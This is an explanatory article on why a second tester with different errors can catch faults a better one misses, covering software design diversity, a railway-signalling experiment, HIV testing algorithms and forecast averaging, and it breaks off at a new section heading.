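# Decorrelated errors in testing and backup systems: why a worse but different tester can catch what a better one misses

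## What does it mean for two testers to make different mistakes?

A second check is an old safeguard, and how much it helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. Two checks have decorrelated errors when a mistake by one barely changes the chance that the other will make it too. The question comes up in software testing, aircraft and nuclear reactor design, medicine, and lately the use of AI models to check the work of other AI models.

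A treasurer adding up a long column of receipts reads a smudged 1 as a 7. Adding the column again will probably give the same wrong total, because the smudged 1 still looks like a 7. A colleague who is worse at arithmetic may read the digit correctly and get a different total, which sends both of them back to the receipts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, start from much the same idea, that people trust a difficult calculation more when a colleague has reached the same answer separately. The treasurer needs the colleague to be right on the few lines where the treasurer went wrong, and the colleague's general record at sums is only a rough guide to that.

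Adding the column again is still useful because it often catches a skipped line or a slip of the pen, which seldom happens twice in the same spot. But it doesn't help with a blind spot, a kind of fault that a tester misses however many times it repeats the test.

### Misses, false alarms and joint misses

A tester is anything that examines an item and reports whether it is faulty, such as a person, a program, an instrument or an AI model. A miss is a real fault that the tester fails to report, and a false alarm is a sound item that it reports as faulty. The miss rate is the share of real faults missed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items reported as faulty. When there are two testers, a joint miss is a fault that neither reports.

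Suppose a batch of work contains 100 faults. Tester A misses 10 of them. Tester B is plainly worse and misses 30. The numbers are invented, but any pair of testers gives a table of this form:

| | B finds the fault | B misses the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A finds the fault** | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| **A misses the fault** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If B's misses had nothing to do with A's, B would miss 30% of the faults that A misses, just as it misses 30% of all faults. That would make 3 joint misses, but the table has 6. Error correlation is this tendency to be wrong on the same items more often than the separate error rates would produce by chance. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, measures it as the ratio of the actual joint failure rate to the rate expected under independence. The ratio is 1 when testers fail independently, and here it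 is 2.

The ratio can also fall below 1. Bishop describes two programs with faults in similar functions, each producing a single binary digit. When wrong, one program always gave a 1 and the other always gave a 0. They could never be wrong together, because the first failed only when the correct answer was 0 and the second only when it was 1.

The totals in the table do not determine how many faults both testers miss. If A misses 10 faults and B misses 30, the number of joint misses could be anything from 0 to 10. With 0 joint misses the pair finds every fault, and with 10 B contributes nothing, although its miss rate is the same in both cases. B's contribution depends on its catch rate on A's misses, which is the share of A's missed faults that B finds. In the table B finds 4 out of 10, well below the 70% it finds over all faults.

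False alarms need a separate table, with sound items in place of faults, and the correlation there may be quite different. Two inspectors can both tend to miss hairline cracks and still raise false alarms for unrelated reasons.

### Copies of one thing, or different things doing one job

Redundancy, in the plain sense, means having a spare that can take over when a unit breaks. It works well against wear and accidents because two identical pumps rarely burn out in the same hour, unless one event, such as a flood or a power cut, disables both. Engineers call that a common-cause failure.

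Copying gives much weaker protection against a mistake in the design. Avizienis (1990) notes in *Software Fault Tolerance* that a copy of a program contains all the dormant faults of the original, so an input that triggers one of those faults will make both fail. The remedy is diversity, which means using different things to do the same job, in the hope that they will have different faults.

Diversity comes in degrees. Two teams may write separate programs to the same specification. Their managers may also require them to use different programming languages or testing methods. A greater degree of diversity is what Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity, where the parts of a system differ in their inputs and in how they work. Their example is an aircraft with several instruments for estimating speed or altitude, each relying on a different physical principle. Avizienis mentions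 a mechanical linkage that backs up an electrical system for moving an aircraft's control surfaces. Testers are structurally different in this sense when they use different evidence, methods or physical principles, so that their errors have different causes.

Copying and diversity are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose machines ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked processors. This setup tolerated 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those failures occurred only when the machine was in a particular internal state, and the two processors were seldom in exactly the same state, so one copy often kept working when the other failed. Running two copies would not have helped with a fault that an ordinary input triggers every time.

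People understood much of this before there were electronic computers. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers and navigators depended on printed tables that people calculated by hand. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, complained about errors in these tables in an 1822 letter. He warned especially that people who calculated separately but relied on the same faulty table would "agree in the same errors". In a July 1834 article on Babbage's engine in the *Edinburgh Review*, the science writer Dionysius Lardner wrote that the "most certain and effectual check upon errors" in computation was to have separate people do the same calculation, and that the check was "still more decisive if they make their computations by different methods". Avizienis regards this as the first suggestion of multi-version computing. Babbage may deserve some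 of the credit, because he supplied most of the article's technical material, according to *Automatic Computation*, a study of his methods.

Lardner also knew that the check could fail. Two people had separately computed the position of a star for the Astronomical Society's catalogue. They agreed in every figure, and both were wrong. When the astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and redid the calculation, he got the same wrong answer on his first attempt.

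Babbage applied the idea to a machine in *On the Mathematical Powers of the Calculating Engine*, a manuscript of December 1837. An operator could arrange a complicated formula in "two or more totally distinct ways", punch a set of cards for each, and run the sets with the same constants. Babbage thought that if the results agreed, one could be "quite secure" of them. (Lardner wrote the proposal to use two human computers that later writers sometimes credit to Babbage.) The modern version began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, where Avizienis first called it "redundant programming". By 1977 it had become N-version programming. In this method, teams that do not communicate write two or more programs to one specification, and another program compares the outputs. The method was based on the conjecture that working separately would greatly reduce the chance of identical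 faults. Later experiments tested how far that holds.

### Four ways of combining verdicts

Two testers who disagree leave somebody with a decision to make, and the rule for making it determines which errors survive.

Under the any-alarm rule, an item counts as faulty if at least one tester reports it, so a fault gets through only if both testers miss it. In the table above, the pair misses 6 faults, while A alone misses 10. However, the pair also raises more false alarms than either tester alone. Suppose the batch also contains 200 sound items, and A wrongly reports 10 of them and B 20, with one item reported by both. Somebody must then investigate 29 false alarms. Designers accept the extra false alarms where a miss could be a disaster. Littlewood and colleagues use as their standard case a plant protection system with two separate channels, either of which can order a shutdown on its own.

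The all-must-agree rule counts an item as faulty only if every tester reports it. It suits cases where acting on a false alarm does serious harm. Under this rule, the same two testers would raise one false alarm instead of 29, but they would miss 34 of the 100 faults, because a fault gets through if either tester misses it. Whether two testers differ in a useful way therefore depends partly on the rule. The any-alarm rule needs testers that miss different faults, but when all must agree, their false alarms need to fall on different sound items.

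A majority vote needs at least three testers. Avizienis points out that comparing two can reveal a disagreement but cannot produce a consensus, so the system has to stop safely or use another procedure. Voting reduces both misses and false alarms, provided that each tester is right more often than wrong and that their errors are not too closely correlated. Suppose three testers with independent errors each miss 10% of faults and wrongly report 10% of sound items. A majority vote would miss 2.8% of faults and wrongly report 2.8% of sound items. The any-alarm rule would cut misses to 0.1% but raise false alarms to about 27%. However, when two of the three testers share an error, they outvote the one that is right.

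Bishop uses a simple calculation to compare majority voting with stopping at any disagreement. If each version of a program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, three versions that vote have a 97% chance of including a fault-free majority. A pair that goes to a safe state whenever its members disagree, which is close to an any-alarm rule, has a 99% chance of being protected, because it is unsafe only if both versions are faulty. If each version has only a 50% chance of being fault-free, the figures are 50% and 75%. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that faulty versions always share their faults. Even so, two versions can be safer than three if stopping is acceptable. A reactor can shut down at the first sign of disagreement, but an aircraft's control system has to keep producing an output during flight.

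Averaging applies when testers give numbers, such as a measurement or an estimated probability that an item is faulty. If one surveyor values a house £10,000 too high and another values it £6,000 too low, their average is only £2,000 too high. Averaging reduces scatter, the part of the error that varies from one estimator to the next. If two estimators' errors have the same typical size *s* and a correlation of *r*, and neither estimator is consistently too high or too low, the typical error of their average is *s* × √((1 + *r*)/2). That is about 0.71*s* with no correlation, about 0.87*s* with a correlation of 0.5, and *s* with a correlation of 1, where the second estimate adds nothing. If both surveyors tend to be wrong in the same direction, for example because they relied on the same outdated sale prices, the average keeps their shared bias.

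### Independent on every item, correlated over all of them

Several of the calculations above rely on the assumption that the testers' errors are independent. That assumption fails more easily than one might expect, and can fail even when the testers have had no contact.

Two equally skilled testers who share no notes can both miss the same fault more often than multiplying their miss rates would predict, because some faults are harder to find than others. This can happen even if, for any particular fault, whether one tester finds it has no bearing on whether the other does. For example, if half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each tester misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, then each misses 30% of faults overall. Multiplying those overall rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 9%. The true joint rate is 1% on the easy faults and 25% on the hard ones, which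 averages to 13%.

The two testers' errors are correlated, even though the testers don't communicate, because both do badly on the same hard faults. If the first tester misses a fault, it is probably a hard one (five-sixths of that tester's misses are), so the second tester's chance of missing it rises from 30% to about 43%. For someone who already knew which fault it was and how hard it was, the first tester's miss wouldn't change the estimate. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that the errors are independent for any given fault but correlated across all faults. Multiplying the miss rates of such a pair gives the correct chance that both miss a fault only if every fault is equally hard.

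The gap can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood and colleagues work through an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two separately written programs would fail together about 370 times in 100,000, whereas multiplying their failure rates gives about 3. Two programs are still better than one, but by much less than multiplication predicts. Littlewood and colleagues trace some of the early optimism about N-version programming to a loose use of the word "independent". Many assumed that if teams worked separately, their programs' failures would be statistically independent.

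This assumes that the same items are hard for both testers. A smudged digit on a receipt is hard for anyone working from the receipt but easy for someone working from the bank statement. If the faults that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the correlation between their misses shrinks. It can even turn negative, and then both testers miss the same fault less often than the product of their miss rates would predict.

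## How can a worse tester add more than a better one?

Suppose a program contains 100 faults and tester A finds 80 of them. There is money for one more tester. Working alone, candidate B finds 75 faults and candidate C finds 50. But B finds just 4 of the 20 faults that A misses, while C finds 10.

| | Faults found alone | Of the 80 that A finds | Of the 20 that A misses | Found by A and the second tester together |
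|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 75 | 71 | 4 | 84 |
| **C** | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90 |

Choosing C leaves 10 faults in the program, and choosing B leaves 16, although B is much the better tester.

C finds half of the faults that A finds and half of those that A misses, so its errors are independent of A's. B adds less because it finds 89% of the faults that A finds but only 20% of those that A misses. If B's errors were also independent of A's, B would find 15 of the 20 faults that A misses, and A and B together would find 95.

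These numbers are invented. Whether real methods behave like B or like C depends on which faults each of them finds hard.

### Why a second run finds less than the first

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, built a model around this information. Its central idea is the difficulty function, which gives the probability that a single run of a given method will miss each particular fault. A run might be an inspection by one randomly chosen engineer, or a batch of randomly chosen test cases. If 30 out of 100 engineers overlook a fault when they inspect the code, its difficulty is about 0.3 for inspection, but it might be 0.9 for testing.

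Write *a* for the difficulty of a fault under method A. The miss rate of A is then the mean of *a* over all faults, with more weight on faults that are more likely to be present. The model assumes that separate runs are independent for any given fault, so two runs of A both miss it with probability *a* × *a*. Over all faults, the joint miss rate of the two runs is the mean of *a*², which splits into two terms:

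mean of *a*² = (mean of *a*)² + variance of *a*

The first term is the product of the miss rates. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from fault to fault. It can't be negative, so a second run of the same method never does better than the product predicts, and does worse unless every fault is equally hard. In the earlier example of easy and hard faults, the variance is 0.04, which is the whole gap between the predicted joint miss rate of 9% and the true one of 13%.

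In the extreme case, a program always gives the same output for the same input. Every fault then has a difficulty of either 0 or 1, so *a*² equals *a* and the second run finds nothing new.

Repeated checks can quickly find fewer faults, even when many remain. Shryane (2003), in *Human error in the design of a safety-critical system*, collected fault logs from firms that prepare the software for railway signals. On one project, the first check of the code found 92 faults, and three more checks found 5, 2 and 0. Functional testing, which examines what the system does without reading the code, then found another 10. One of the 5 faults found in the second check was an old one that nobody had corrected, so the later checks caught only 6 of the 16 faults that the first had missed. The decline was less steady on another project, where four checks found 53, 3, 8 and 7 faults, although 3 of the last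 7 concerned cosmetic changes.

The same thing happens with AI models that scan code for security flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) studies a scanner in which fixed rules pick out suspicious pieces of code and an AI model then judges each one. The paper reports ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. On average, a second scan added 32 new ones and a third added 18, and all ten together produced 243. Nobody confirmed that these were real vulnerabilities, so the figures are better evidence of how much the scans varied than of how well they worked.

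Repeated scans face a harder limit with real vulnerabilities. That version of Pillow contained 21 that its developers later disclosed and fixed. Sixteen never reached the AI model, because the rules did not pick them out or a filter then removed them. Their difficulty was 1 on every run, so they were a blind spot that repetition could not fix. Repetition helped a lot with the five that did reach the model. A typical scan reported one of them, and ten scans together reported four.

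How much a second run of the same tester helps varies from one set of faults to another. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security company's benchmark, AI models found 158 of the flaws on the company's reference list at least once, counting each model setup's finds separately. They found 134 of these in all five identical runs. Only 14% of the models' other reports appeared in all five. A second run would therefore have changed the list of reference flaws found very little, but the list of other, doubtful reports a good deal.

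### What a second method changes

Now let the second run use a different method, B, and write *b* for the difficulty of a fault under B. For any given fault, both methods miss it with probability *a* × *b*. The joint miss rate is the mean of that product:

mean of *ab* = (mean of *a*) × (mean of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and zero if there is no such tendency. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. This happens when A and B have opposite weaknesses, and the pair then misses fewer faults than it would if their misses were independent.

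The tester from the earlier example misses 10% of one half of the faults and 50% of the other. A second tester with the opposite weakness misses 50% of the first half and 10% of the second, so each tester misses 30% overall. In either half, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.1 × 0.5, so together they miss 5% of all faults. They would miss 9% if their overall misses were independent, and using either tester's method twice would miss 13%.

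Independence is therefore a poor target for someone choosing a second method. Littlewood and colleagues think negative covariance is more plausible for fault-finding methods than for separately written programs, because people can deliberately choose methods suited to finding different faults.

### Equally good methods

If A and B are equally good, is one run of each always better than two runs of either? Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is, provided that "equally good" means that two runs of A leave the same share of faults as two runs of B. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products:

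mean of *ab* ≤ √(mean of *a*² × mean of *b*²)

The left side is the joint miss rate of the mixed pair. On the right, the mean of *a*² is the joint miss rate of two runs of A, and the mean of *b*² is that of two runs of B. If both means equal *m*, the right side is also *m*, so the mixed pair misses at most as many faults as two runs of either method. It misses fewer unless *a* and *b* are equal for every fault, in which case A and B are the same method in the model.

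Mixing the two methods will help a little even if they share most of their hard faults, because the proof does not require a negative covariance.

The result extends to several methods. Suppose three methods are interchangeable, so that exchanging any two of them throughout a plan doesn't change the expected result. Then the best way to use three runs is to run each method once. With five runs, a 2-2-1 split beats 3-1-1. In general, the best plan spreads the runs as evenly as possible. A project manager can only apply this rule after deciding what counts as one run of each method, for instance how many test cases count as equal to a day of an analyst's time. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that cost will often be a suitable unit.

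Some faults cause a failure every day and others once in a century, so a method that finds many faults may do little for reliability. Littlewood and colleagues therefore give a second version of all these results, in which they weight each fault by the share of the program's failures it causes. The algebra stays the same, but two methods that are equally good at finding faults may not be equally good at preventing failures.

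### The railway-signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment that psychologists had run before the model existed. The experiment concerned the software that stops a railway from setting two conflicting routes at once or moving a set of points under a train. Eighty-eight students learned the basic rules of signalling, then some trained as code checkers and the others as functional testers. The checkers read the code on a screen and compared it with the rules. The testers operated simulated points, signals and sections of track to see whether the system would allow an unsafe action or block a safe one.

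Each student examined two programs, each containing eight planted faults. Either method could in principle find all of them. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The share of checkers who missed a fault is an estimate of how hard it is to find by checking, and likewise for testing.

The table gives the results for Program 2. Its first two columns of figures are the observed miss rates, and the other three are calculated from them by multiplication.

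| Fault | Checkers who missed it | Testers who missed it | Two checks both miss | Two tests both miss | One of each both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F21 | 22.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| F22 | 81.5% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 7.7% | 22.6% |
| F23 | 59.3% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| F24 | 14.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 89.2% | 14.0% |
| F25 | 44.4% | 27.8% | 19.7% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| F26 | 29.6% | 77.8% | 8.8% | 60.5% | 23.0% |
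| F27 | 22.2% | 80.6% | 4.9% | 64.9% | 17.9% |
| F28 | 77.8% | 27.8% | 60.5% | 7.7% | 21.6% |
| **Mean** | **44.0%** | **49.3%** | **25.3%** | **32.9%** | **17.9%** |

Testing missed more of the faults than checking did, 49.3% compared with 44.0%. But replacing the second check with a test would cut the share of faults left from 25.3% to 17.9%. In a program with eight faults, that means about 1.4 left instead of 2.0.

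The reason is that testers and checkers tend to miss different faults, as the individual rows show. Two faults, F22 and F28, account for more than 60% of what two checkers both miss, and a tester finds each of them 72% of the time. Testers do badly on F24, F26 and F27, but a checker catches most of those. A checker misses F24 14.8% of the time and a tester misses it 94.4% of the time, so the chance that both miss it is 14.0%. With one of each, every fault has less than a 30% chance of getting through, and the average across the eight faults, from the last column, is 17.9%. If the two methods had been independent, that average would have been 21.7%, so the covariance is about −0.038.

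In Program 1, checking missed 41.2% of the faults and testing missed 47.2%. Two checks would leave 23.5% of the faults, two tests 28.2%, and one of each 19.9%. If the two methods missed faults independently, the mixed pair would leave 19.4%, so they tended slightly to miss the same faults (the covariance is about +0.004).

The mixture still does better than two checks in Program 1, because repeating the check adds the full variance of the difficulty of checking, about 0.065, to the chance of missing a fault. Replacing the second check with a test adds 2.4 percentage points, since testing has the higher miss rate, but it cuts the 6.5 points added by repetition to 0.4 points for the slight overlap between the methods. The net reduction is a little under 4 points.

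According to Shryane, checkers and testers find different faults hard because their tasks require different work. To discover from the code that two conflicting routes can both be set, a checker has to work out which way trains would cross each section of track and translate that into a label, and people often get that translation wrong. A tester simply tries to set both routes. Checkers have the advantage when the code for a route mentions an unrelated section of track, which makes the railway refuse a safe movement. A checker can see the stray reference, but a tester may have to try every section on the layout to discover its effect. In Shryane's own analysis of the experiment, checkers missed 47% of the faults that made the railway unsafe, and testers missed 29%. Of the faults that only made it less usable, checkers missed 32% and testers missed 70%.

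### How far the experiment can be trusted

These figures come from beginners doing a simplified task. Littlewood and colleagues call them university computer science students, but Shryane's thesis describes them as science students from four universities and two sixth-form colleges, with a mean age of 20. Professional signalling engineers might have different or fewer weaknesses.

The faults were few and were not a random sample. Shryane chose the categories of fault for the series of experiments partly because they were common in the firms' logs and partly because checkers and testers had differed widely on them. Choosing them this way tends to make the two methods look more complementary than they would be on ordinary work, so the results are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be on a real project.

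The result also depends on which participants are excluded. Littlewood and colleagues dropped 25 of the 88 without giving reasons. Shryane dropped only three, two testers who found nothing and one checker who found everything, and then formed every possible pair from the remaining 38 checkers and 47 testers. Across both programs, two checkers together found 80% of the faults, two testers 71%, and one of each 82%. The 2-point advantage over two checkers was not statistically significant, even in a test that treated thousands of overlapping pairs as separate observations. With Littlewood and colleagues' smaller group, the advantage is 5.5 points, since two checks would leave 24.4% of the faults and one check and one test would leave 18.9%.

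Shryane's experiment gives good support to the claim that a second run of the same method adds less than it would if misses were independent, and weaker support to the claim that a mixture beats two runs of the better method. Based on the individual miss rates in the larger group, two checkers with independent misses would find 85% of the faults and two testers 76%. Both kinds of pair found 5 percentage points fewer. Mixed pairs found 1 point more than the predicted 81%.

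It also leaves out false alarms, as the model does. In Shryane's logs from real projects, 16% of reports were false alarms, and somebody had to answer each one. If C in the opening example raised ten times as many false alarms as B, a manager might reasonably choose B.

### When the better method is worth using twice

A negative covariance guarantees that one run of each method will beat two runs of the worse one, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that two runs of the better method may still do best.

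A little algebra shows where the line falls. The square of *a* − *b* can't be negative, and multiplying it out and averaging over all faults gives:

joint miss rate of A and B = average of the joint miss rates of AA and BB − half the mean of (*a* − *b*)²

Here AA means two runs of A, and BB two runs of B. The mixture therefore always does at least as well as the average of the two repeated pairs, whatever the covariance. It beats the better pair only if the mean of (*a* − *b*)² is larger than the gap between the pairs. In Program 2 that mean is 0.225 and the gap is 0.076, so the mixture clearly beats both. If the second method is very weak, the gap is wide, and the mixture wins only if the two methods have very different patterns of misses. Suppose that B misses 10% of one half of the faults and 12% of the other, while A misses 60% and 50%. The covariance is slightly negative, but two runs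 of B miss 1.2% of the faults, while one run of each method misses 6%.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the warning with their railway data. They separate faults that involve the direction of a train across a section of track, which are hard for checkers to find, from all the others. Direction faults made up a quarter of the planted faults, and they then imagine a new program in which direction faults make up half. Testing becomes the better method in that program. They estimate that two tests would leave 19.2% of the faults, while one test and one check would leave 19.4%, even though the covariance between the two methods is negative.

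That estimate treats all faults of one kind as equally hard to find, which ignores some of the variance and makes repeating a test look better than it is. Repeating the calculation with the 16 individual faults gives 23.4% for two tests of the same type and 19.5% for one of each. The warning is mathematically correct, but in this example the mixture would probably have done better.

A recent study of AI reviewers leaves the question open. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one review by each of two models caught 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that had written the material. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other, higher-scoring model.

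Outside an experiment, hardly anyone knows the difficulty of each fault. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) says the function is hard to determine, and as a first approximation it uses a method's average miss rate for every fault. The survey acknowledges that this loses the differences between methods, which are the reason for using the function. A related cost model, in *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), does assign credit correctly, because it counts a fault in a technique's favour only if the techniques before it missed that fault. By that rule, B in the opening example earns credit for 4 faults and C for 10.

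Sorting faults into kinds and estimating each kind's miss rate from past projects is more practical, but the result depends on how the faults are sorted. In Shryane's data, the true covariance between checking and testing was −0.0127. Grouping the faults by the signalling rule they broke gives an estimate of −0.0010, which almost hides the benefit. Grouping them by whether they affected safety or usability gives −0.0148, which slightly exaggerates it.

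A manager who can't measure the covariance may still be able to adjust the effort. Littlewood and colleagues suggest giving the weaker method more time, in their case by having testers run more test cases, until it performs as well as the stronger one. The Cauchy–Schwarz result then guarantees that one run of each method is at least as good as two runs of either, and the manager doesn't need to know which faults are hard for which method. The guarantee requires the methods to perform equally well when each is used twice, which equal miss rates in a single run don't ensure.

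## How much worse may the second tester be?

A second tester can help even if it is far worse than the first, and one that is nearly as good can do harm. Whether it helps depends mainly on the rule for combining the two verdicts, and a little algebra gives the break-even condition for each rule.

### When one alarm is enough

Under the any-alarm rule, the second tester's benefit depends only on which of the first tester's misses it catches. In the earlier example, candidate B finds 75 of 100 faults, but only 4 of the 20 that tester A misses. A tester that found only 5 faults in total would be a better partner if A had missed all 5.

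False alarms set the limit. Only those on items that A passed count, because somebody already has to investigate the items that A reported. The second tester is worth having if:

cost of a missed fault × extra faults found > cost of a false alarm × extra false alarms + cost of running the tester

Candidate C finds 10 of the 20 faults that A missed. Suppose that A also passed 1,000 sound items, that B wrongly reports 20 of them and C reports 200, and that each false alarm costs £50 to investigate. If both candidates cost nothing to run, finding B's 4 extra faults costs £1,000 in false alarms, or £250 per fault, while finding C's 10 costs £10,000, or £1,000 per fault.

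C finds 6 more faults than B and costs £9,000 more, or £1,500 per additional fault. A should work alone if a missed fault costs less than £250, B is the better partner between £250 and £1,500, and C is better above that. A manager who compared C only with having no second tester would choose C whenever a missed fault cost more than £1,000. If each missed fault cost £1,200, that manager would save £2,000 with C, but B would have saved £3,800.

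A high catch rate on A's misses doesn't show that a tester is any good. Tossing a coin to decide whether to report each item that A passed would find about 10 of the 20 missed faults, as many as C finds. It would also raise about 500 false alarms, at a cost of £2,500 per fault found, the same as investigating everything that A passed. To do better than chance, a tester must report a larger share of A's missed faults than of the sound items that A passed. Those shares are 50% and 20% for C, and 20% and 2% for B.

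### When every tester must agree

Under the all-must-agree rule, a second tester can't find anything new. It can only clear some of A's false alarms, and in doing so it will also throw out some of the real faults that A found. It is worth having if:

cost of a false alarm × A's false alarms that it clears > cost of a missed fault × A's real finds that it fails to confirm + cost of running the tester

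A second tester that wrongly reports 20% of sound items could still clear all of A's false alarms if its own fell on other items, while one that wrongly reports only 1% would clear none if A wrongly reports the same items.

HIV testing applies this rule on a very large scale. A false positive can put a healthy person on lifelong treatment, so the World Health Organization (WHO) wants three consecutive positive tests before a diagnosis. Until 2019 it accepted two in countries where more than 5% of the people tested had HIV. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2024) explains that the share has since fallen below 5% in most testing services. When fewer of the people tested have HIV, a larger share of the positive results are false.

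WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) tell countries to choose the first of three tests for its ability to detect infections, because a negative result ends the process. They choose the second and third for their ability to give uninfected people a negative result. Among rapid tests, the first may give false positives for up to 2% of uninfected people, but the second and third for only up to 1%. The first test is allowed a higher rate because the other two will correct most of its false positives.

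The African Society for Laboratory Medicine's training presentation *Evidence and rationale for using WHO HIV testing strategies and algorithm* (2023) uses an example in which each test detects 99% of infections and wrongly reacts to 2% of uninfected people. If 1,000 out of 100,000 people have HIV, one test gives 1,980 false positives. Requiring a second positive result leaves 40, and requiring a third leaves 0.8.

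The third test adds little cost because few people reach it. WHO cites a model in which 1% of the people tested have HIV. In that model, going from two tests to three cuts false diagnoses from 47.4 to 0.95 per 100,000 people and adds $1,632 to a cost of about $365,000, or roughly $35 for each false diagnosis avoided. The number of infected people who receive a negative result rises from 10 to 12. About seven or eight more receive an inconclusive result, and WHO says to retest them 14 days later.

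Both sets of figures treat the tests' false positives as independent. In WHO's figures, the third test reduces the number of false diagnoses by a factor of 50. This is correct only if the third test reacts to 2% of the uninfected people who have already had two false positives. The real share could be much higher. The guidelines report more false positives in people who also have dengue, visceral leishmaniasis or sleeping sickness, and in people who have taken part in some vaccine trials. In these cases the cause is in the person's blood, so it may affect more than one test.

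WHO wants at least 99% of positive HIV diagnoses to be correct, which limits how often the tests in a programme can share false reactions. On WHO's figures for a population in which 1% have HIV, the programme would meet that standard as long as the third test reacted to no more than about 21% of the false positives left by the first two. If only 0.5% have HIV, the limit is about 10%. A third test that wrongly reacts to 2% of uninfected people in general could exceed either limit if it shared enough of its false reactions with the other two.

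For this reason WHO advises countries to study combinations of products before buying them, to find three tests that share the fewest false reactions, or none. The guidelines recommend repeating these studies every three to five years. WHO's *Toolkit to optimize HIV testing algorithms* still includes a protocol for measuring shared false reactions, along with a product-selection tool dated February 2026.

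### When the majority decides

Some HIV programmes have used the third test as a tiebreaker when the first is positive and the second negative, so that two positive results out of three are enough for a diagnosis. On ASLM's assumptions, this would give about 78 false positives per 100,000 people, compared with 40 if the first two tests both had to be positive and 0.8 if all three did. WHO advises against tiebreakers, which accounted for 123 of 129 false positives in one study it cites.

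Majority voting makes more sense when the two kinds of mistake are about equally serious. Adding weak voters can still make the result worse. Suppose three testers have independent errors, and call their chances of being right *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, with *p*₁ the highest. The majority differs from the best tester's verdict only when the other two both vote against it. That improves the result with probability (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ × *p*₃, when the best tester is wrong and the others are right. It makes the result worse with probability *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃). Comparing the two and rearranging, the vote beats the best tester if:

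*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) × *p*₃/(1 − *p*₃) > *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)

Each fraction is a tester's odds of being right. A tester who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Two partners who are each right 70% of the time have odds of 2.33, which multiply to 5.4. This is more than 4, so the vote is more accurate than the best tester alone and is right 82.6% of the time. If the partners are right only 65% of the time, their odds multiply to 3.4 and the vote is right 78.7% of the time, so the best tester should decide alone. The break-even point for two equal partners is 66.7%.

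The more accurate the best tester is, the more errors its partners can make relative to it. If the best tester is 90% accurate, two equal partners must each exceed 75%, so each can make up to two and a half times as many errors as the best tester. If the best tester is 99% accurate, they must each exceed about 91%, so each can make up to about nine times as many.

If the errors are not independent, the odds formula fails, but counting cases still shows whether the vote helps. It helps if the cases where the best tester is wrong and both partners are right outnumber the cases where the best tester is right and both partners are wrong. Two partners who are right 70% of the time and always agree will win every vote, so the group will also be right 70% of the time, less often than its best member.

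Adding one weaker tester to the best one can't raise accuracy in this simple setting. If the two agree, nothing changes, and if they disagree, the best choice is to follow the better one. A weaker second tester becomes useful when the testers give more than a yes or no.

### Averaging two estimates

Two numerical estimates can always be combined with weights. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, restate their result. Write *σ*₁ for the typical size of the better forecaster's error, *σ*₂ for the worse one's, and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors. If neither is consistently too high or too low, the weight on the worse forecast that gives the smallest error variance (the average squared error) is:

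(*σ*₁² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

The better forecast gets the rest of the weight. The worse one deserves a positive weight whenever *ρ*, the correlation between their errors, is below *σ*₁/*σ*₂. If the worse forecaster simply copied the better one and added random noise, the correlation would be exactly *σ*₁/*σ*₂, and the copy would deserve no weight. A worse forecast therefore gets a positive weight if its errors are less correlated with the better one's than a noisy copy's would be.

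Often nobody knows the best weights, and people take a plain average. This is a stricter test for the worse forecast, because it gets half the weight whatever its quality. Write *r* for *σ*₂/*σ*₁, the ratio of the typical errors. If the better forecast has an error variance of 1, the plain average has a variance of (1 + *r*² + 2*ρr*)/4, which is below 1 if:

*r*² + 2*ρr* < 3

The table gives the largest value of *r* at which the second forecast still helps.

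| Correlation of errors | Plain average | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, the second forecaster's typical error can be up to 73% larger than the first's and a plain average of the two forecasts will still be more accurate than the first alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit falls to about 5%.

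A forecaster with an error variance of 1 might choose between two partners. The first is equally good, but the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, so averaging their forecasts lowers the variance only to 0.90. The second partner's typical error is 1.5 times as large as the forecaster's but uncorrelated with it. A plain average with this partner lowers the variance to 0.81, and giving the partner the best weight, 31%, lowers it to 0.69. With the best weights, an uncorrelated partner could have a typical error three times the forecaster's and still be as useful as the first partner.

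### Negative weights

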